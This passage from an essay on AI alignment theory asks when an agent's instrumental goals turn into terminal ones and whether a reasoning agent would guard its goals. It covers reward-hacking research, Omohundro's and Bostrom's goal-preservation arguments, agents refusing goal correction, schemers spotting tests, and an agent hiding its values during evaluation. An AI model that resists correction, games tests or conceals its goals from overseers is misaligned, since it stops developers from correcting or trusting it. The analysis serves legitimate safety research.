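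The usefulness test applies here in principle. A researcher could give the AI an episode whose score will not affect its training, its use or its later influence, and see whether it still works for the score. The test depends on the AI believing this, and a schemer has good reason to suspect a trick, so continued effort would be weak evidence that it had come to value reward. It would be more informative if the AI stopped trying, because that would suggest the score was still a means.

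Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, is a more practical place to look. A model that learns to hack as a means to reward might keep hacking when doing so no longer brings reward, or become dishonest more generally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks and the other on examples without hacking. The researchers tested both on coding tasks that encouraged hacking and on three sets of questions about deception, and concluded that learning to hack causes some misaligned behaviour.

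However, both versions scored 0% on the researchers' main measure of misalignment. On the same questions, an internal pattern of activity that the researchers call a "toxic persona" was stronger in the version that had learned from hacks. They regard this as suggestive evidence that the pattern could give early warning of wider bad behaviour.

These comparisons show that the effects of training on hacks can spread beyond the original task, which is different from a means becoming an end. Hacking is still useful in coding tasks that encourage it, so the model may be using it as a means. The model also learned from finished examples, so it may have picked up hacking as a way of behaving, or as part of a character who behaves badly, without first treating it as a route to reward. To apply the usefulness test, researchers would need tasks where hacking is possible but gains the model nothing,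 and where an honest solution is at least as easy. If the model kept hacking after being told this, that would be better evidence that hacking had become an end, though the model might still be acting out of habit.

Keys and chests would be a good setting for a direct test of whether practice alone can produce displacement:

1. Train an agent on both kinds of maze until it reliably ignores surplus keys, and save a copy.
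2. Continue training the agent only in mazes where every key is useful.
3. Train a second copy for just as long on both kinds of maze, as a comparison.
4. At intervals, switch learning off and test all three in mazes with surplus keys.

If the agent from the second step were the only one to start collecting surplus keys, training would have changed how it treats something it had used as a means, even though keys were never rewarded. The researchers would still need to find out whether keys had become an end or the agent had only come to overestimate what they lead to. Further training with useless keys wouldn't settle this, because it could remove a new end as well as correct a wrong estimate. This is easier to find out with a language model, because the researchers can tell it that the extra keys open nothing and see whether that alone makes it stop.

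## Whether a reasoning agent would keep its ends above its means

Training can change an agent's goals without giving the agent any say in the matter. But an agent that understood itself well enough might see such a change coming and stop it. The argument that it would do so has three premises:

1. The agent judges any change to itself by the terminal goals it has now.
2. By those goals, turning a means into an end would make things worse.
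3. The agent can notice such a change and prevent it.

Suppose an agent wants only prizes, and someone offers it an upgrade that would make it also want keys for their own sake. The agent foresees that it would then spend time collecting useless keys and get fewer prizes. It refuses the upgrade because it currently places no value on the extra keys.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is, from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk transcript based on the paper, he explains that a system should be especially careful about changing itself because the effects last for the rest of its existence. A faster algorithm would help it for all that time, but a change that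 subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly for just as long by the standard of its current goals. He gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them.

Omohundro also gives a reason to expect an AI to have a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without reaching a city they like better. Competitors can exploit preferences like these. An AI that can rewrite itself would look for every such weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet, and would remove the ones it could fix without using too many resources. He concludes that it would come to act as if it had a single consistent utility function.

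Bostrom's argument assumes less than this. He argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals. The agent in the locked room therefore has a reason to keep wanting prizes, but not to keep wanting keys once they are useless.

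Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, including several in which an agent would deliberately acquire a new end. They also assume that an agent has definite ends by which to judge a change.

### Does a capable agent need a fixed goal at the top?

Some alignment researchers accept that an agent with one fixed top-level goal would protect it, but question whether an advanced system would have that structure, since people are capable without it. For example, someone whose everyday values give no guidance on which charity to support may adopt a more general principle, such as doing the most good, and then limit it where it conflicts with values they already had. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds it odd that researchers call a system autonomous while assuming that its goal is fixed, since philosophers generally use the word for the stronger capacity to set one's own laws.

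Chess programs are another awkward case, because they play better than any human but don't resist being switched off. More computing power wouldn't change this, because they model the board and not the machine they run on. Omohundro's talk begins with a chess robot that does resist, and he thinks his argument applies to any sufficiently powerful system, including neural networks and theorem provers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes a narrower claim about future systems that have a utility function over states of the world. It sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its time, which only maximise expected reward, partly because an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether developers will build systems with such utility functions.

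One reply is that unstable goals may become stable over time. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf has a reason to get rid of human Alice. Both would be better off with a permanent compromise than endlessly undoing each other's work. All versions of an unstable agent can therefore agree that its goals should stop changing, even though they disagree about which goals to keep.

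This may explain how an agent comes to have fixed goals, but it doesn't protect the original ones. If an agent sometimes wanted prizes and sometimes wanted keys, its compromise between the two would include keys as an end. The pressure towards consistency may also be weak. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them, and that it saves the effort of correcting them. The same is probably true of mildly inconsistent preferences.

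### Ends as entrenched means

A deeper objection is that terminal goals are not a separate class. On this view, people start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. Goals differ in how much they influence other goals and how hard they are to replace, but none is terminal by nature.

Supporters compare this with the genes for chlorophyll, the green pigment that lets plants use sunlight. These genes arose early and other genes evolved to work with them, so evolution can't easily replace them without breaking what depends on them. Nothing makes them the purpose of the plant, though so much else in it depends on them that the rest of its evolution can look like a way of passing them on.

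If this is right, the first premise leaves unclear which goals the agent uses to judge proposed changes. An agent that has fetched keys for years may have many plans that depend on keys. Its goal of getting keys might then have some influence on how it judges those changes, including one that would make the goal harder to remove.

The main reply is that some wants are plainly not derived from others. A person who eats spinach only because they think it is healthy will probably stop if they learn that it isn't. A person who likes the taste of chocolate can want it without any belief about what it leads to, and even when they have a good reason to avoid it. Hardening is also far from universal, since many people work for years at jobs they never come to love, and people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it.

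The reply works because entrenchment and dependence on a belief are different properties. Many people have an entrenched goal of filing tax returns, but they would drop it at once if governments abolished taxes. A liking for a particular sweet may fade within a month, but it doesn't serve any other goal while it lasts. The usefulness test measures dependence, so it still separates means from ends even if an agent's goals vary in how entrenched they are.

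Supporters of the entrenchment view could answer that an agent can't create a goal without making it slightly terminal, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. Companies do sometimes find that staff hired for one purpose have become hard to dismiss and now push the leaders around. But a planner that recalculates the key's value in each room creates no lasting goal of getting keys, so the answer could be true only of agents that lack the resources to do this. And if a company's leaders could press a button that kept it to its original purpose, with no drawbacks, they would presumably press it. Hardening may therefore show that agents lack a way to keep to their original ends, which would cast doubt on the third premise, rather than that they have no ends to protect.

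### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) challenge the second premise, which seems obvious because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to get it. They argue that giving up a goal need not be a failure of instrumental rationality, which is the requirement to take the means to one's ends. While the agent still has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. After it gives up the goal, any failure concerns something that is no longer its goal. So the agent is never failing at a goal while it has that goal.

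In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. She did what her goal required for as long as she had it.

Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she omits a necessary means even though she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one without the button. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because an agent that gives up the goal never fails at it while still having it.

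The critics have the stronger argument, because an agent is irrational in this way when it neglects a necessary means to its end, whether or not it still exists when the failure would occur. Someone who needs to catch an early train and doesn't set an alarm has made a mistake that evening, even if they die in their sleep and never miss the train.

The disagreement is partly about what a goal is. Southan describes a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Some critics have in mind a mechanism that selects whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. Such a mechanism would not give up the goal, because doing so would make the result less likely.

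How an agent evaluates its future therefore matters a lot. Suppose an agent has ten rooms left and would get the prize in half of them. After the first room, it could switch to wanting only keys, which it would get in every room. It would then ignore the prizes.

| How the agent scores its future | Keeps wanting prizes | Switches to keys | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rooms by its present goal | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |
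| Each room by the goal it will have then | 5 | 9.5 | Switches |
| Only the next room, by its present goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | Has no preference |

The agent in the first row maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the situation at time t and V₀ is how the agent values situations now. The agent in the second row maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is how it will value situations at time t, so it has a reason to adopt whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

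Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. They don't predict that an AI will give up its goals, and they don't assume that agents work like those in the second or third row. Even if they are wrong about Marian, the second premise applies only to agents like the one in the first row. Whether an agent is like that depends on how developers design and train it, so one can't assume it of every intelligent system.

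A short horizon causes a similar problem for an agent that does use its present goal. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, but plans only two steps ahead. If killing wouldn't produce any extra paperclips in those two steps, the AI would see no downside to dropping the condition against killing. Similarly, if an agent looks ahead only to rooms where every key is useful, wanting keys for their own sake would make no difference, so the agent would have no reason to seek or resist that change.

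### Ends worth acquiring

An agent can sometimes serve its present goals better by turning a means into an end. David Schmidtz's 1994 essay *Choosing Ends* discusses cases where coming to value something for itself is the best means to an end a person already has. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child. They may not like children, but they expect to come to value the child for its own sake. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which involves coming to value the child.

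The need for trust also gives an artificial agent a reason to change its final goals. Suppose a locksmith could lend the agent a key to a prize worth 10, and the agent would lose 1 by returning the key. An agent that valued only prizes would keep the key after getting the prize, so the locksmith refuses to lend it. If the agent came to value returning what it borrows, and the locksmith could verify this, the agent would get the key and end up with 9 instead of 0. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Omohundro describes a related case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, where an agent deters attacks by coming to value retaliation even when retaliating leaves it worse off.

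An end adopted to win trust has to last after the trust is no longer needed. An AI that wants only paperclips might expect its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but they would know it would break the promise once they could no longer threaten it. It might therefore make their welfare one of its ends. If it later became too powerful to stop, betraying them would serve its original goal, but it would no longer want to. If it could easily drop the new end, the programmers would have little reason to trust it.

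Saving effort is a weaker reason to acquire an end. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points in every room by working out what a key is for. If it wanted keys for their own sake, it would avoid this loss but lose 5 points in each room where keys are useless, so the change would raise its score only if keys were useless in fewer than 2% of rooms. But the agent could save the same effort by following a standing rule to fetch keys, which it could cancel if circumstances changed. A capable agent should prefer the rule, especially if it recorded the rule's purpose, as *Creating Friendly AI* recommends.

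Bostrom adds that an agent may delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. If the prize mattered only in rare rooms, the agent might delete the prize from its utility function and keep a simpler goal. Omohundro considers such deletions unlikely.

The second premise is therefore a good general rule with some exceptions. In cases involving trust, the agent causes its own goal displacement deliberately and with good reason. This is less worrying than accidental displacement, because the agent has weighed the new end against its existing ones. But the result may still be bad for other people. For example, an agent that had come to value retaliation might keep retaliating when there was nothing left to deter.

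### Protecting a goal that nobody has written down

Omohundro's own argument poses a problem for the third premise. He expects that the designers of the first advanced systems may leave those systems' goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm". As quoted in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, he warns that if a system's objectives are only implicit in a complex program, "future modifications are unlikely to preserve them". He concludes that the system will want to work out what its objectives are and make them explicit.

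The post that quotes Omohundro questions this conclusion, with some reason. A system would want to preserve its objectives only if it already used them to judge changes to itself. Omohundro assumes in his talk that the system can at least model the future effects of its actions and reason about them. A program that merely behaves as if it had a goal may not do this. It might reliably fetch keys and reach prizes without any process that evaluates how a change to its code would affect the number of prizes it reaches.

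An agent could also make a mistake when it writes down its goals. If the learner with cached values inferred its goals from its many trips to a useless key, it could conclude, as an outside observer might, that it valued keys for their own sake. If it then recorded that conclusion as a terminal goal and acted on it, an outdated estimate would become an end. Omohundro's remedy for accidental change could therefore cause goal displacement. A careful agent would run the usefulness test on itself before recording a goal.

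An agent's goals may also change before it learns to protect them. The same post quotes a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI first improves itself haphazardly, which may change its values, and only later learns to improve itself while guaranteeing that its values stay the same. Its values then "freeze (forever)". If a means had become an end during the haphazard stage, the AI would preserve that new end too. The agent that collected surplus keys in Langosco and colleagues' mazes had learned to overvalue them even though, as far as anyone knows, it could not reason about its own training.

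Even an agent that foresees a change in its goals may not be able to prevent it, and a simple ban on altering itself would probably not be enough. Omohundro imagines designers who make a system feel nauseous whenever it considers changing its own code. He argues that if changing the code would help the system achieve its goals, it would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the work. An agent's own ban could fail in the same way. The agent might leave its goals untouched but build a helper that pursued keys for their own sake, and get fewer prizes as a result.

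### Which agents meet the premises

The form of an agent's subgoals affects how well the argument applies to it.

| Form of the subgoal | Judges changes by its present ends | Sees that promoting the subgoal is worse | Can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with no stored subgoals | Only if it models its own future goals | If it looks far enough ahead | If it controls changes to its goals |
| Cached values | No | No | No |
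| Stored records | Only if it reasons about its own records | If it follows the links to the parent goal | Yes, if it controls the records |
| Manager and worker | The manager might | The manager might | The manager can stop giving the order |
| Pattern in a trained network | Not known | Not known | Only if it can influence its training |
| Text in a language-model agent | It can, if it learns of the change | Often, by reasoning in words | It can protect its files, but has little control over its weights |

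The learner with cached values fails at the first step. It can compare the values of situations in the room, but it can't represent "me after a change to my values" as a situation to compare. The planner does much better if its model of the world includes itself.

*Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems* argues that a subroutine's role is to achieve the goals of the part that called it, and that some of the subroutine's own goals may be implicit and come from higher up. A worker that resisted changes to its current target would be protecting something that is only a means to the manager's ends. The three-premise argument therefore applies to the agent as a whole, and a worker that met all three premises itself would be a danger to that agent.

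Language-model agents are the hardest to classify. Such an agent can explain why a means should not become an end, and it can keep its main goal in a file and reread it. But training acts on its weights, which it can't normally inspect or edit. It could still try to influence training through its behavior, and researchers have reported models that appear to do this to protect their existing goals.

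The agents best able to defend their ends thus tend to be those in which means are least likely to replace ends unnoticed, because a planner or a well-designed set of records already keeps the two connected. Replacement is more likely to happen through changes in learned values and network weights, which agents are least able to see or prevent.

### Guarding the wrong ends

An agent that met all three premises would protect whatever ends it had, including mistaken ones. Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of the games it has won. If its designers make the utility function "increase this count", the robot can raise the number without playing. Omohundro gives this as a reason to define the goal by what should happen in the world. But by his argument, a robot with the badly defined goal would resist anyone who tried to correct it.

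The same reasoning applies after a partial displacement. Suppose an agent that once wanted only prizes now also values each key at 1 point, and fetching a useless key delays it enough to lose half a point in prizes. Its designers offer to remove its desire for keys. In each room with a useless key, the agent would gain half a point by its original goal but lose half a point by its present goals, because it would give up a key worth 1 point to save 0.5. It therefore refuses the repair for the same reason that it would once have refused to be given a desire for keys.

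Bostrom thinks protecting final goals may matter even more to a software agent than surviving. An agent that can copy itself or move to another machine may have little reason to preserve a particular body, but a copy with different goals would be no use to it. Such an agent might let people shut down one of its copies and still resist attempts to correct its goals.

Some researchers would rather build an agent that is uncertain about its ends and treats people's corrections as evidence of what those ends should be. If such an agent had come to overvalue keys, it would treat an objection as evidence that it might be wrong, which would remove its reason to resist being corrected. However, it would also be vulnerable to mistaken or dishonest corrections.

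Developers need to look for displacement in an agent with fixed ends before the agent can protect itself. After that, an agent that has come to value keys, and knows its developers would remove this desire if they found it, has a reason to leave useless keys alone during the usefulness test.
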